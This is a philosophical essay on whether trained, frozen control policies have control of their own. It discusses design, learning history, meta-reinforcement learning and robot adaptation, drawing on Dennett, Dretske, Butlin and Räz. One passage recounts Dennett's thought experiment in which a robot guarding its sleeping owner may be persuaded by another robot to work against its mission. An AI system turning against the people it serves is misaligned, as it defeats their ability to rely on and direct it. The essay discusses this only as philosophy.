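If heavier loads push the growth factor to 1.8, control fails until the company raises k from 0.7 to 1.3. The fast loop can't adjust k, and the slow loop can't respond to a gust, so control by one doesn't reduce control by the other. The Class III component described by Kagan and colleagues has both loops in one device, which responds quickly to each input and adjusts its own sensitivity more slowly.

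A policy can shape the world while the world is shaping it. Catching a fall takes some plasticity and some empowerment at once, because the lean has to influence the torque and the torque has to influence the next lean. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* proves that a system can't maximise both over the same stretch of time, and suggests that systems might alternate between them. But the theorem only limits their sum, so it doesn't justify dividing a policy's life into a phase in which the world shapes it and a phase in which it shapes the world.

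Two controllers can coexist like this only if both are still working. If the company goes out of business and its robots keep running, the slow loop has stopped and only the policy is in control. The division also depends on the loops running at clearly different speeds. If a system updates some of its weights several times during a single fall, it may be impossible to say whether a new action or a new rule saved it.

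## Whether being designed or trained takes control away from a policy

Anyone who knows what Huang and colleagues trained the two-wheeled robot to do can predict much of its behaviour without looking at its weights. If somebody bumps the robot, it will probably straighten up and carry on towards its target. Dennett calls this kind of prediction the design stance. We take it towards an alarm clock when we expect it to ring at the time we set, without knowing what is inside. If the clock is broken, the prediction fails and we have to examine the mechanism. Nobody designed the robot's weights one by one, but training selected them for earning reward, so we can use the reward formula to predict the robot's behaviour as we use the clock's design to predict when it will ring.

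The design stance is only a method of prediction, but it invites an argument about control:

1. A policy behaves as it does because of what its builders wanted it to do.
2. The purposes in its behaviour are therefore the builders' purposes.
3. To control something is to direct it towards one's own purposes.
4. So the control belongs to the builders, or to the training process that did their work for them.

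*Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay, 2006) describes an older, similar argument about thought. Critics of artificial intelligence such as John Searle hold that a computer's states have only derived intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something. A shopping list is about milk only because somebody wrote it with milk in mind, and on this view a computer's states likewise get whatever meaning they have from its programmer. If meaning can be derived in this way, perhaps purposes and control can be too.

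### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett used the idea of design to reach the opposite conclusion, first in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) and again in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). In his thought experiment, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for four hundred years. You could put it in a well-chosen building, but a building can't move if someone decides to build a freeway through it. So you have engineers put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and avoid danger.

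You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, and some of their robots may try to exploit yours, so it also has to judge quickly which of them to cooperate with. You can't list the right responses in advance because you can't foresee the circumstances. Dennett writes that "you must cede fine-grained real-time control to it". The robot may even work against you, for example if another robot persuades it to give up its mission.

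The argument about builders implies that all the robot's purposes are still yours, however far it strays. Dennett calls this view client centrism and objects that the same reasoning would make a person's purposes really those of their genes. Natural selection shaped human bodies to preserve genes, much as you had the robot built to preserve you. Dennett recommends granting instead that a sophisticated enough artefact can have purposes of its own, even though it owes its existence to somebody else's project.

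This is mostly about meaning and purpose, and philosophers have disputed it on those grounds. In *How to Psychoanalyze a Robot*, Levy (2003) discusses another of Dennett's imagined robots, whose designers can't interpret its utterances, and argues that original intentionality would survive even if someone built such a robot. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett recalls being dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed the comparison with genes, since he considered the biology behind it uncontroversial.

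Nanay thinks part of the biology is controversial after all. In one example, an animal has two offspring, only one of which has a useful new trait. The one without it dies young, and the other passes the trait on to a daughter. According to the philosopher Elliott Sober, mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and her uncle's death had no influence on her. In his view, selection removes animals but doesn't give any of them their traits. Several philosophers, including Nanay, have replied to Sober, but Dennett's argument depends on their being right.

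Gradient descent doesn't raise the same difficulty, because when a policy does badly, it changes that policy's weights rather than just removing the policy. Training may therefore explain a policy's responses more directly than natural selection explains an animal's traits, which would somewhat weaken the comparison with genes.

The point about control still holds, because it never depended on the genes. Whoever the robot's purposes belong to, the sleeper can't steer it. The point also applies to much simpler machines, such as the two-wheeled robot, which never forms a new goal or comes under bad influences. Dennett says that treating plants and other simple survival machines as nothing more than that leaves none of their behaviour unexplained, and he might well say the same of the two-wheeled robot. But it is still the plant that turns itself towards the light.

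In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins compares genes to a chess programmer, who can give the program knowledge and hints about strategy but can't help once the game has started. Genes act by building proteins, which is far too slow for dealing with a predator, so they build a nervous system beforehand and leave it to respond. Dawkins still says that genes control behaviour, though only indirectly, so both sides of the present dispute could quote him. His comparison adds a point about ability to the argument from an absent optimizer. Many chess programs play far better than their programmers, who could not have chosen the winning moves even if they had sat beside the board. The program therefore can't merely have passed on choices they had already made.

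### Why Dretske treats learning differently from design

In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004), Fred Dretske, another philosopher, distinguishes two kinds of cause, which allows design and training to count as causes without competing with whatever happens at run time. A triggering cause comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause is whatever made that trigger lead to that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

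In the corridor, the bump is the triggering cause of the change in torque, and training is a structuring cause, because it connected that kind of lean to that kind of torque. The first premise of the argument about builders is true if it refers to structuring causes. But a programmer is a structuring cause of the cursor's movement, and it would be odd to conclude that the programmer moves the cursor whenever you move the mouse.

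Dretske distinguishes between structuring causes, however, and thinks that behaviour counts as action only if learning structured it. Butlin explains the view with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and because pecking in that state is rewarding, the bird learns to peck whenever the state occurs. The state came to cause pecking partly because it reliably indicated pellets. For Dretske, the state therefore represents a pellet, and the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

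A thermostat also has an internal state that indicates something and causes something, but an engineer connected the state to its effect, knowing that it went with low temperatures. Dretske gives a similar example from botany, the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must track the season, but selection among the plant's ancestors connected that state to the change of colour. In neither case did the correlation create the connection during the individual's own history, and Dretske thinks this keeps the behaviour from being governed by anything like the system's own thought.

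On Dretske's view, a history of learning makes behaviour the system's own, so training is a reason to attribute control to a policy, contrary to the argument about builders. The case for control would be weaker if somebody had programmed the policy by hand. Dretske didn't draw this conclusion about machines. In 1993 he wrote that real intelligence can't be artificial, because it has to come from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already written about artificial networks that learn.

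Dennett objected that Dretske gives no good reason for preferring learning to evolution or design, if all three can set up the same connection. Butlin first answers that without a learning requirement, thermostats and flowers would count as agents. Butlin admits this is unsatisfying, adds that agents should have some independence from what their designers knew, and then grants Dretske the point to move on to a different problem.

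### Learning from what an action leads to

Dretske's conditions are also too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learns to assign each picture to one of 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects that pattern to the output "panda" because of that correlation. So AlexNet satisfies Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be doing anything in the sense that the bird is. Butlin proposes that the learning must also be sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later.

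Q-learning shows what this involves. Take a program that faces two doors. The left door pays 1 point and ends the game. The right door pays nothing but leads to a room where pressing a button pays 10. The program keeps an estimate for each action, starting at zero, and after each action moves that estimate halfway towards a target:

```
target = reward now + 0.9 × (best estimate in the next room)

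first visit    right door:  0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0       estimate stays at 0
               button:      10                    estimate rises to 5
second visit   right door:  0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5     estimate rises to 2.25
               button:      10                    estimate rises to 7.5
```

The estimate for the left door can never go above 1, so after two visits the program rates the right door higher, even though that door itself has never given any points. Credit for the 10 points has moved back to the action that made them possible. This can't happen in AlexNet's training, because the network's answer doesn't affect which picture comes next.

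Butlin proposes that an agent must produce some of its outputs as a result of this sort of learning. A robot programmed to take an efficient path through a particular maze acts instrumentally, but it hasn't learned to. A planning program that receives a finished model of its world from a programmer doesn't qualify either, however far ahead it searches. So a system can meet the search requirement for control without being an agent in Butlin's sense, while a reflex-like policy trained by Q-learning is one.

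Butlin also thinks that a system gradually becomes an agent as learning explains more of its outputs, and that freezing the system doesn't undo this. Butlin is defining agency rather than control, but if a history of reward-sensitive learning is what qualifies a system, the two-wheeled robot's policy qualifies.

Butlin concluded in 2022 that a language model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent, because its outputs during that training don't affect its later inputs. Developers now commonly train such models further by reinforcement learning, which can make them sensitive to how their outputs affect later inputs. Both kinds of training shape the resulting frozen model, and it may be impossible to say which one accounts for a given sentence.

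### Owning a mechanism by learning it

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, applies the idea directly to control. An agent has to own the mechanism that produces its actions, and Räz argues that it can come to own that mechanism only by learning. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued in 1998 that ownership is essentially historical, and had noted how much a child learns in becoming responsible. If a surgeon secretly implants a device that makes somebody want to give away their savings, for example, the wish is in that person's head but doesn't seem to be theirs.

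Räz tests the thesis on a small program called projective simulation. Briegel and Müller had argued in 2015 that this program is an agent, because the memory that generates its outputs has its roots in its own learning history. The program plays a defender in the "invasion game". An attacker shows an arrow and then moves one place to the left or right, and the defender has to move to the same place to block it. At first the defender has no information about what the arrows mean. For each arrow it has two weights, one for each move, and both start at 1:

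```
chance of a move  = its weight / sum of the two weights for that arrow
after each round:   all weights drift slightly back towards 1,
                    and a move that blocked the attacker gains 1
```

So the defender begins by guessing. If we ignore the drift, eight successful blocks after a right arrow raise one weight to 9 and the chance of blocking the next such attack to 90%.

After 250 rounds, the arrows' meanings reverse. One version of the learner falls from over 90% success to under 10%, much worse than guessing, and then climbs back. Drift speeds up the recovery by shrinking the old weight. Without it, a defender with weights of 9 and 1 would need 80 successful blocks in the new direction to get back to 90%. But faster drift also lowers the best success rate the defender can reach while the arrows' meanings stay the same.

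Räz compares this learner with three other defenders:

| Defender | Before the reversal | Just after it | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | over 90% | under 10% | over 90% |
| Hard-wired to follow the arrows | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hard-wired to switch moves after a failure | about 100% | one failure per arrow | 100% |

Räz denies that the hard-wired follower has control, even when it plays perfectly, because its designers determined all of its behaviour. The learner's first few moves don't count as actions either, because the designers' starting weights and a random number generator determined them. Its later weights reflect what worked, rather than the designers' choices or chance, and Räz describes them as very simple reasons that belong to the program.

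The last defender in the table is a difficult case for this view. It plays better than the learner, and its moves also depend on which of its earlier moves succeeded. Räz still doesn't consider it even a rudimentary agent, because its designers specified how it reacts to every possible history. Räz concludes that real learning requires the mechanism that produces the action to be able to change in interaction with the environment, and that being influenced by the past is not enough.

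But the learner's rule for updating its weights is as fixed as the rule for switching. Given all the arrows and rewards so far, it determines the chance of each move. Räz acknowledges that the learning rule and the network's structure come from the designers, and treats this as a limit on how much control the program has. The two defenders do differ in how much their designers had to know, but this looks like a difference of degree. The switching rule works because somebody knew that one of two moves is always right. If rewards were unreliable, the switcher would abandon a good move after every unlucky round, whereas the learner's weights would average over the bad luck.

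A second experiment supports the idea that learning can supply what designers didn't. The same kind of program must find its way through a maze with 46 open squares, and it is rewarded only at the goal. Its first attempts take several hundred steps on average. After training it needs about 15, and the shortest route is 14. Nobody gave it the route, and storing the best route for every possible maze would be impractical, because if each of the grid's 54 squares may or may not hold a wall, there are about 18 quadrillion layouts. Räz therefore regards the route as the program's own discovery.

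### Freezing the defender

The learners in these experiments keep learning as they play. Suppose someone freezes the defender's weights just before the arrows reverse. The defender still blocks over 90% of attacks until the reversal, but then blocks fewer than 10% and never recovers. In the long run it does about as badly as the hard-wired follower, even though it learned its policy.

Räz's requirement that the mechanism be able to change could mean that it must have been changeable while the system was acquiring it, in which case the frozen defender and the two-wheeled robot both meet the requirement. It could also mean that the mechanism must still be able to change now, and then neither system meets it. The argument about ownership supports the first reading, since people don't ordinarily lose what they have acquired just because they stop acquiring more. The experiment with the reversed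 arrows supports the second, because it shows the advantage of still being able to learn.

Suppose two defenders have the same weights, but one is frozen and the other is still learning. When both see a right arrow, each moves right with the same probability and by the same steps. The learner updates its weights only after it finds out whether the move succeeded, so the update can improve its later moves but can't guide this one. On the second reading, the learner controls its move and the frozen defender doesn't, which is odd because the difference lies in an update that hasn't happened yet and contributes nothing to the move. The ability to keep learning is better understood as control over how a defender plays across many rounds, which the frozen defender has lost.

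What we count as the mechanism also matters. The defender's whole memory of the game is four numbers. A frozen recurrent network could in principle carry those numbers in its internal activations and update them by the same rule after every round. Its weights would never change, but it would recover from the reversal just as the learner does. Räz's demand therefore excludes only frozen policies with nothing inside them that can make these updates.

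### Who did the learning

All of these historical views assume that the thing that acts is the thing that learned. That is plausible for projective simulation, because the learning rule is part of the program that plays the game. But for the two-wheeled robot, a separate program, the optimizer, changed the network's weights, and the optimizer never ran on the robot.

This opens a gap in Räz's argument, which is that the learned weights must be up to the model because they aren't up to the designers and aren't random. With a separate optimizer, the weights could instead be up to the training process as a whole, including the optimizer, the reward and the simulator. If that whole process was the learner, then under the requirement that control be learned, control belongs to the whole process, and the network on the robot is only one part of it.

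When a trainer gives a dog a treat for sitting, the dog's brain changes itself. In reinforcement learning, engineers arrange for the reward, but the optimizer, not the network, makes the changes. In that respect the network seems less like the dog than like the connections in the dog's brain, which also don't determine how they change.

A defender of the policy can answer that the dog sits by means of those connections, and would still sit on command if it lost the ability to form new ones. Similarly, the optimizer altered the network's connections, but the trained policy no longer needs it to act. Butlin requires only that an entity's outputs result from a process that includes the right sort of learning. On that wording, the network needn't have carried out the learning itself, just as the dog's connections didn't. This answer seems reasonable, but it gives up part of what made ownership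 attractive. Räz described a system that finds things out for itself by acting on the world. A network whose weights are rewritten by an external program fits that description less well, a difference that is easy to miss when we say "the policy learned".

### The same weights with different histories

Suppose two physically identical robots run networks with exactly the same weights. One network was trained, and an engineer typed in the other by hand. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, since an 8 MB file can hold about two million numbers. If both robots have the same things in memory and receive the same bump, they will produce exactly the same torques. Both will straighten up, or both will fall if their motor wires are reversed.

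A requirement of past learning distinguishes these robots, because only the trained network has the right history. Butlin accepts this kind of result. In one of Butlin's cases, a system learns to copy whatever a reinforcement learner does through supervised learning. On Butlin's view, the system behaves like the original but isn't an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to the effects of its outputs. Butlin also accepts that a "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, wouldn't be an agent at first.

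Copying makes this harder to apply to real robots. The network on the two-wheeled robot is a copy, like almost every frozen policy in use, and a company may load the same file onto a thousand machines. Butlin's claims are about particular running systems, not algorithms, and the system now running on the robot never took part in training. If copying breaks the history, hardly any deployed policy is an agent. If the copy keeps the history, a system can have the right history by inheriting the results of learning it didn't do.

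The second option is more plausible, and Butlin's account gives it some support, because reward-sensitive learning still explains why the copy does what it does. But it makes the typed network hard to exclude. If the engineer chose each number because it would help keep the robot upright, then a process sensitive to consequences also explains that network's outputs, although the process took place in the engineer's head. Butlin can reply that the engineer's reasoning isn't learning by the system. But the copy didn't do the learning that explains its behavior either, unless we treat the training network and its thousand copies as a single system.

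Dennett discusses an argument of this kind with Dretske, who held that we could build an artefact that acquires original intentionality but not one that has it from the start. Dennett asks how much contact with the world would be enough, and suspects there is no sharp threshold. He also finds it strange that a system's own past should count while earlier environments, working through natural selection or the knowledge of engineers, don't, even when they produce the same structure. He still thinks Dretske is partly right, because a record of learning is a good symptom of a disposition to respond suitably to new things, which matters more than any particular past.

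A policy's history seems most useful as evidence about what the network will do. It is reasonable to expect a robot to fall over if its network came from a random number generator and has not been tested, and to expect more of one whose network has a long training record. Once you know that the two networks have the same weights, the record provides no further evidence about their behaviour.

History may also settle what counts as success. A heart that stops pumping is failing, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. In the same way, if the trained robot starts to spin on the spot, it is failing at what training selected its policy for. If its network had come about by chance, there might be nothing it was supposed to do. Control means bringing behaviour towards a result, but the robot's behaviour has other results too, such as worn tyres. One could therefore argue that only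 history determines which result counts.

But we can rule out tyre wear as the thing controlled without looking at history. If we push the robot harder, its torques increase by about as much as it takes to get it upright again. If we change the condition of the tyres, the network doesn't respond unless the robot leans or moves differently. These responses identify staying upright, at least roughly, as what the network controls, and they are the same in both networks. So we can say that a robot caught itself without knowing how it was trained, though we may need that history to say that it malfunctioned.

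### A designer who foresees everything

Design may still seem to take control away when the designer knows exactly what will happen. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes such a designer in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). In a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out which arrangement of atoms will bring it about and assembles them into a zygote in a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later, he considers what to do, judges for good reasons that a certain action is best, and performs it, exactly as Diana planned.

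The "zygote argument" then runs as follows:

1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie doesn't act freely and isn't morally responsible for what he does.
2. In a deterministic universe, nothing relevant separates Ernie from a person who began life in the ordinary way.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is morally responsible.

A version of the case for policies replaces Diana with an engineer who has a perfect simulator. She wants a robot to turn left at a certain corner at noon next Tuesday, and she chooses its weights because she has calculated that with them it will. One might think that she controls the turn and the robot only carries it out.

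Compatibilists, who hold that people can act freely in a deterministic universe, can reject either premise. To reject the second, they must find a relevant difference between Ernie and everybody else, and Diana's foresight is the obvious candidate. This reply would let nearly all trained policies keep control, because real engineers don't have such foresight. Huang and colleagues, for example, didn't plan their robot's failures in roughly 5% of trials. But the reply has the uncomfortable implication that a policy would lose control as its engineers' simulators got better, even if its weights stayed the same.

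The better reply rejects the first premise. If the same atoms had come together in Mary by ordinary conception, with no goddess involved, the resulting man would have the same thoughts as Ernie and do the same thing for the same reasons. If that man is responsible, as compatibilists believe, it is hard to see how a plan formed thirty years earlier could make Ernie any less responsible when it plays no part in Ernie's deliberation. An opponent of compatibilism will start instead from the judgment that Ernie isn't responsible and conclude that neither man is. The example doesn't settle which side is right.

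Being designed doesn't have to take away control in the thin sense, however. Mele describes Ernie as ideally self-controlled, and his argument requires this because it is directed against the view that such self-control is enough for freedom. Diana may take something from Ernie, but not his ability to adjust what he does to his circumstances. The engineer with the perfect simulator doesn't take that ability from her robot either. She knows that it will turn left because she knows how it will respond to the corner. If it didn't respond to corners, she would have had to plan something else.

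Moral responsibility is a separate question from control. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996), Dennett holds that a system can be morally responsible only if it can have beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires, and he finds little of that capacity in the chess computer Deep Blue.

Diana's case would be different if she stayed to watch Ernie and nudged him whenever he seemed about to change his mind. She would then be adjusting her actions to his, and she would have at least part of the control. Räz remarks that a system's lack of control is easiest to see when somebody else has control. An operator who overrides the robot's torques by radio takes control away from the policy for as long as the override lasts, and could do so just as well if nobody had ever trained the policy.

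## What frozen policies adjust without further training

Swapping the motor wires on the two-wheeled robot reverses the effect of every torque. A bump is a milder change, because the lean it causes shows up directly in the sensor readings. Many frozen policies can probably respond only to what they observe, and not to a change in what their actions do. But since 2016 researchers have trained networks that can adjust to both, including some that drive real robots.

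### Training across many tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning draws a new task for each episode, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy on one task. The network isn't given the task's identity, and training adjusts its weights to raise the reward over the whole episode. A network with memory can use its first few steps to identify the task, and so do better than a network without memory, which can learn only what works best on average.

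```
slow loop, during training only:
    draw a task and clear the network's memory
    run the fast loop for one episode
    adjust the weights towards more reward per episode

fast loop, during training and afterwards:
    action = policy( observation, last action, last reward, memory; weights )
    memory = update( observation, last action, last reward, memory; weights )
```

Freezing the network stops the slow loop and leaves the fast one running. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tested how much the fast loop can do alone. In their simplest task, the network chose between two options 100 times per episode, and each option paid out with a hidden probability that changed from episode to episode. After 20,000 training episodes, they set the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new ones. The frozen network lost less reward to bad picks than two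 standard algorithms designed for such problems, but more than another, the Gittins index, which is optimal or close to it. (This comparison uses the best five of 100 training configurations.) When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance. So its success depended on the rewards it received during the episode, not on stored knowledge of which option was good.

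In another of their tasks, a frozen network gives up immediate reward for information. One of ten ordinary options, the winner, gives a reward of 5, and the rest give 1. An eleventh option gives a tenth of the winner's number, so a reward of 0.2 means that option 2 is the winner. With five picks, the network learned to take the eleventh option once and then the winner four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying the ordinary options one by one until it found the winner would earn an average of 11.

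Duan, Schulman and colleagues published the same idea in the same month, in *RL²* (2016). They describe the weights as storing a fast learning algorithm and the activations as storing that algorithm's state on the current task. With ten picks among five options, their network earned 6.7 on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index and 5.0 for random picks. With 500 picks among 50 options, it earned 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The gap closed when they trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index, so the network could represent a better procedure than the slow reinforcement learning loop had found.

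A network also explored each of 1,000 new mazes twice, keeping its memory in between. In small mazes, its successful routes to a hidden target averaged 52.4 steps the first time and 39.1 the second. Sometimes it explored again as though it had never found the target. It had been trained with only two attempts per maze, and its routes got slightly longer again in a third, fourth and fifth attempt.

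Researchers now usually call this in-context reinforcement learning. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) defines it as adaptation in which the record of a system's interactions changes but its parameters don't. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that performance on a new task improves as this record grows, even when the task differs a lot from those in training. It argues that the only plausible explanation is a reinforcement-learning process inside the forward pass, the computation that turns the network's inputs into an output.

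*Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) builds on earlier proofs that, with suitable weights, each layer of a simplified transformer carries out one step of temporal-difference learning. The same kind of update passed credit back to the right-hand door in the Q-learning example, but here the estimates change while the weights stay fixed. The paper extends the claim to a more standard kind of transformer and averages its test results over 300 random tasks, using the same weights for all of them. However, the network in these tests only predicts how much reward a given policy will earn and doesn't choose actions. The proofs also don't show what happens inside a large network that nobody constructed for this purpose.

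### The mouse gets a second round

To see what memory adds, suppose the mouse on ice now plays two rounds. A coin toss beforehand decides which side is more likely to have the cheese, and in each round the cheese is on that side with probability 0.9. The mouse still slips one time in four and chooses without seeing the cheese. After round one it can tell where the cheese was, because it knows where it landed and whether it ate.

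```
round one, either choice:
    0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.50

chance that the cheese is on the same side in both rounds:
    0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

round two, heading for where the cheese was:
    0.82 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.25 = 0.66
```

A mouse without memory succeeds 50% of the time in both rounds, whatever rule it follows. A mouse with memory improves from 50% in the first round to 66% in the second, although its weights don't change. If the game continued and this mouse chose the side where the cheese had been most often, it would reach 69% by round four. A mouse retrained for the favoured side succeeds 70% of the time.

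So far, the mouse has adapted only to the odds on the cheese. The effects of its actions depend on the ice, which the rule "head for where the cheese was" does not account for. If the mouse slips three times in four, the rule succeeds only 34% of the time in round two.

If training also varied the ice, with half the episodes on each kind, the best rule for round two would be to repeat a choice that got the cheese and switch after one that didn't. This rule would succeed 58% of the time on either kind of ice. Räz's hard-wired switching defender followed the same rule, but here the rule would have to come from training.

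| Frozen mouse | Round one | Round two, slips 1 in 4 | Round two, slips 3 in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Memory, trained on the better ice | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| Memory, trained on both kinds of ice | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The last mouse copes with a change in how its actions work, at the price of doing a little worse on the ice that the other mouse knows. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments is very close to the middle row. It used the same odds, 0.75 and 0.9, with the better side chosen at random for each episode. When their network got a reward through a slip, it tended to change its choice and aim for the place where the reward had been. (Neuroscientists often read this pattern as a sign of planning, though Wang and colleagues warn that other readings are possible.)

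A mouse that remembers earlier rounds passes the causal test if we treat those rounds as experience that changed its rule, but not if we treat them as an input to the rule. Kenton and colleagues say that a mouse could become aware of a change through repeated trials, and over many rounds this one does. If somebody puts the cheese mostly on the left, it ends up going left. But one could draw the whole game as a single diagram, in which the mouse observes round one before round two. That diagram is also accurate, and in it the mouse's rule is always "head for where the cheese was".

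Strictly, the mouse fails one of the additional checks, in which the experimenter makes it land on a random square whatever it chooses. An agent in their sense should then stop tracking the cheese, because its choice no longer matters, but the mouse trained on the better ice will keep heading for where the cheese was. To pass, it would need training in which its choices sometimes had no effect, and a default choice for those occasions. Real animals don't respond optimally to every change either.

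### A robot whose wheels lock

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) describes a harder case, in which one network was trained in simulation to control about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them with wheels. The network receives no description of the body it controls. Its memory can reach back many seconds, while most walking policies use a few hundred milliseconds of history. The memory also carries over after a fall, so training could reward the network for doing better on its next attempt.

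They then ran the trained network on real robots without retraining it. While a four-legged robot was rolling on its wheels, they locked the wheels in software. This changed what the robot's actions did, which showed up as a mismatch between commands and results. The robot soon began to walk, and it went back to rolling when they unlocked the wheels.

Other tests went further outside the training range. A four-legged robot with one knee locked tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and was walking on its other three legs after two or three seconds, although training had included no three-legged robots. After Liu and colleagues cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before it began to swing its thighs widely enough to move. A two-legged robot without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

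These demonstrations come from a company, Skild AI, and have no reported success rates. In simulated tests on ten robot models that were not in training, the network scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal, and 0.98 when it first had five seconds to adapt. A policy that received a description of the body but had only a short memory scored 0.78. Policies trained specifically for each robot scored 0.99.

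For a controlled comparison on a real robot, there are the trials by Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*. They used two networks with fixed weights. One estimates the robot's joint limits and the mass of its trunk from the last 0.4 seconds of movement, and the other chooses actions using those estimates. In the comparison condition, the second network received the description of a normal robot throughout. Each condition had ten trials:

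| Change to the robot | Fixed description | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Front leg limited to 30% of its range | 20% success | 80% |
| Front leg limited to 10% | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg load | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg load | 0% | 50% |

The same weights choose the actions in both columns. The columns differ in whether the system detects changes to its body at run time, so better training of the second network can't explain the difference in success. Training did set the range, however, by covering loads of up to 7 kg.

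Outside that sort of range, a policy with fixed weights can fail completely. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes a walking robot whose policy failed every trial with a 15 kg load and every trial on oiled plastic. To adapt the policy, the researchers gathered about half an hour of real-world data for each condition, used it to correct a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and retrained the policy inside that model. The retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on the oil.

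### Learning, or looking at the ball

In 2020 several AI alignment researchers argued online about what to call this. Some had taken the early experiments as striking evidence that learning algorithms, and perhaps mesa-optimizers too, emerge inside trained networks. A critic replied that the result was basic theory. A program that plays Pong moves the paddle according to where the ball is, and a program faced with unfamiliar options chooses according to which of them have produced rewards. Both policies depend on their observations. When a task hides something important, the best policy has to depend on past observations, so training will produce such a policy if it works at all.

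The critic accepted that the frozen network learns and that this learning takes place in its activations. Both "conditioning on observations" and "a separate learning algorithm" seemed to the critic reasonable descriptions of it. But the critic objected that nobody should have been surprised, and that good behaviour can't show whether a network searches internally.

I think the critic was right, and this helps with the question of control. Duan and colleagues point out that an unknown task can be treated as a hidden part of the state. A locked knee is then something for the policy to infer from evidence, like the position of a ball that has gone behind a wall. They trace the idea to the dual control theory of 1960, where "dual" meant controlling the state and one's estimate of it together. This weakens the suspicion about frozen policies, which rested on the assumption that a policy can observe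 the state of the world but only retraining can deal with how its actions work.

Frozen policies adapt to different degrees, which one participant in the exchange illustrated with weather forecasting. A forecaster that knows rain tends to persist will predict better after seeing one wet day, which hardly counts as learning. If the weather instead shifts among several patterns, such as rain alternating with sun, long streaks of rain or a repeating cycle, the forecaster has to work out the current pattern from recent days. As the number of patterns grows, at some point a general ability to adapt becomes simpler than a list of them. Participants called the modest end of this range "task location", in which the network only identifies which of its known tasks it has been given.

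The two-round mouse is plainly at the end where a policy only locates a familiar task, since it has two possibilities and one clue. The robot that found a three-legged gait is some way further along that range. A policy doesn't need to be at the far end to have thin control. Someone who tests the brakes of a hire car is also only locating a familiar task, and she is in control of the car while she does it.

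### Updates that arrive too late

The same exchange produced an argument that a network sometimes has to do its own learning. A training algorithm can use the outcome of an action only after the policy has acted. If the weights change only after an episode ends, the policy itself must learn anything it has to discover during the episode to act well. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* relies on this in a model of the brain. The model's weights stay fixed during each 500-trial session, so the network's activity has to track what happens from one trial to the next.

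Another participant objected that engineers could update the weights after every step, so gradient descent could make the same change before the next action. The argument from timing strictly covers only what has to happen within a single step. The objector suggested a different reason why memory does better. To choose well among unfamiliar options, a network needs to keep a tally of the rewards from each. Activations can switch to a new tally immediately, while gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, in a space that may not be well suited to keeping tallies.

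The timing of updates affects efficiency while a system is still training. It doesn't matter for a frozen policy, which receives no updates. According to *Beyond Linear Attention*, such a policy can adjust only through its forward pass as it processes new context.

Language-model agents also adapt this way, though they may learn less from success than one would expect. A typical model has no separate running memory, so it works from the text in its context at each step. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) considers frozen models whose context is a plain record of past attempts and their rewards, and concludes that they use this record in a way closer to imitation than to reinforcement learning. The benefit of stored experience also varies by task. In tests by Tablan and colleagues, Mistral Large failed one task in all four attempts without a store of rules and passed it three times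 out of four with one, while Claude Sonnet 5 passed another task once without its store and never with it. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can still refine how a model uses the experience it retains.

### Whether stored learning still counts

People who assign control to training can reply that the optimizer also did this adapting, because it had amortized it during training (Mittal and colleagues call this implicit amortization). Duan and colleagues describe the mix of training tasks as a prior that they want to "distill into the agent". Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for a single robot. On this account, that computing had already produced the three-legged gait before anybody locked a knee.

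A frozen network can't detect that its way of learning no longer fits and replace it with a better one. In some of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the two options were linked, so that if one was good, the other was bad. Networks trained on linked options did very well on other linked options, but on independent options they did worse than networks trained on independent ones, presumably because they kept treating a poor result from one option as evidence that the other was good.

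But the network can still be in control when its way of learning does fit. Suppose the brakes of the hire car turn out to be weak. The driver presses, the car slows too little, and she presses harder. After a minute she has adjusted. Evolution and years of driving other cars shaped the way her brain adjusts, but she is the one working the brakes.

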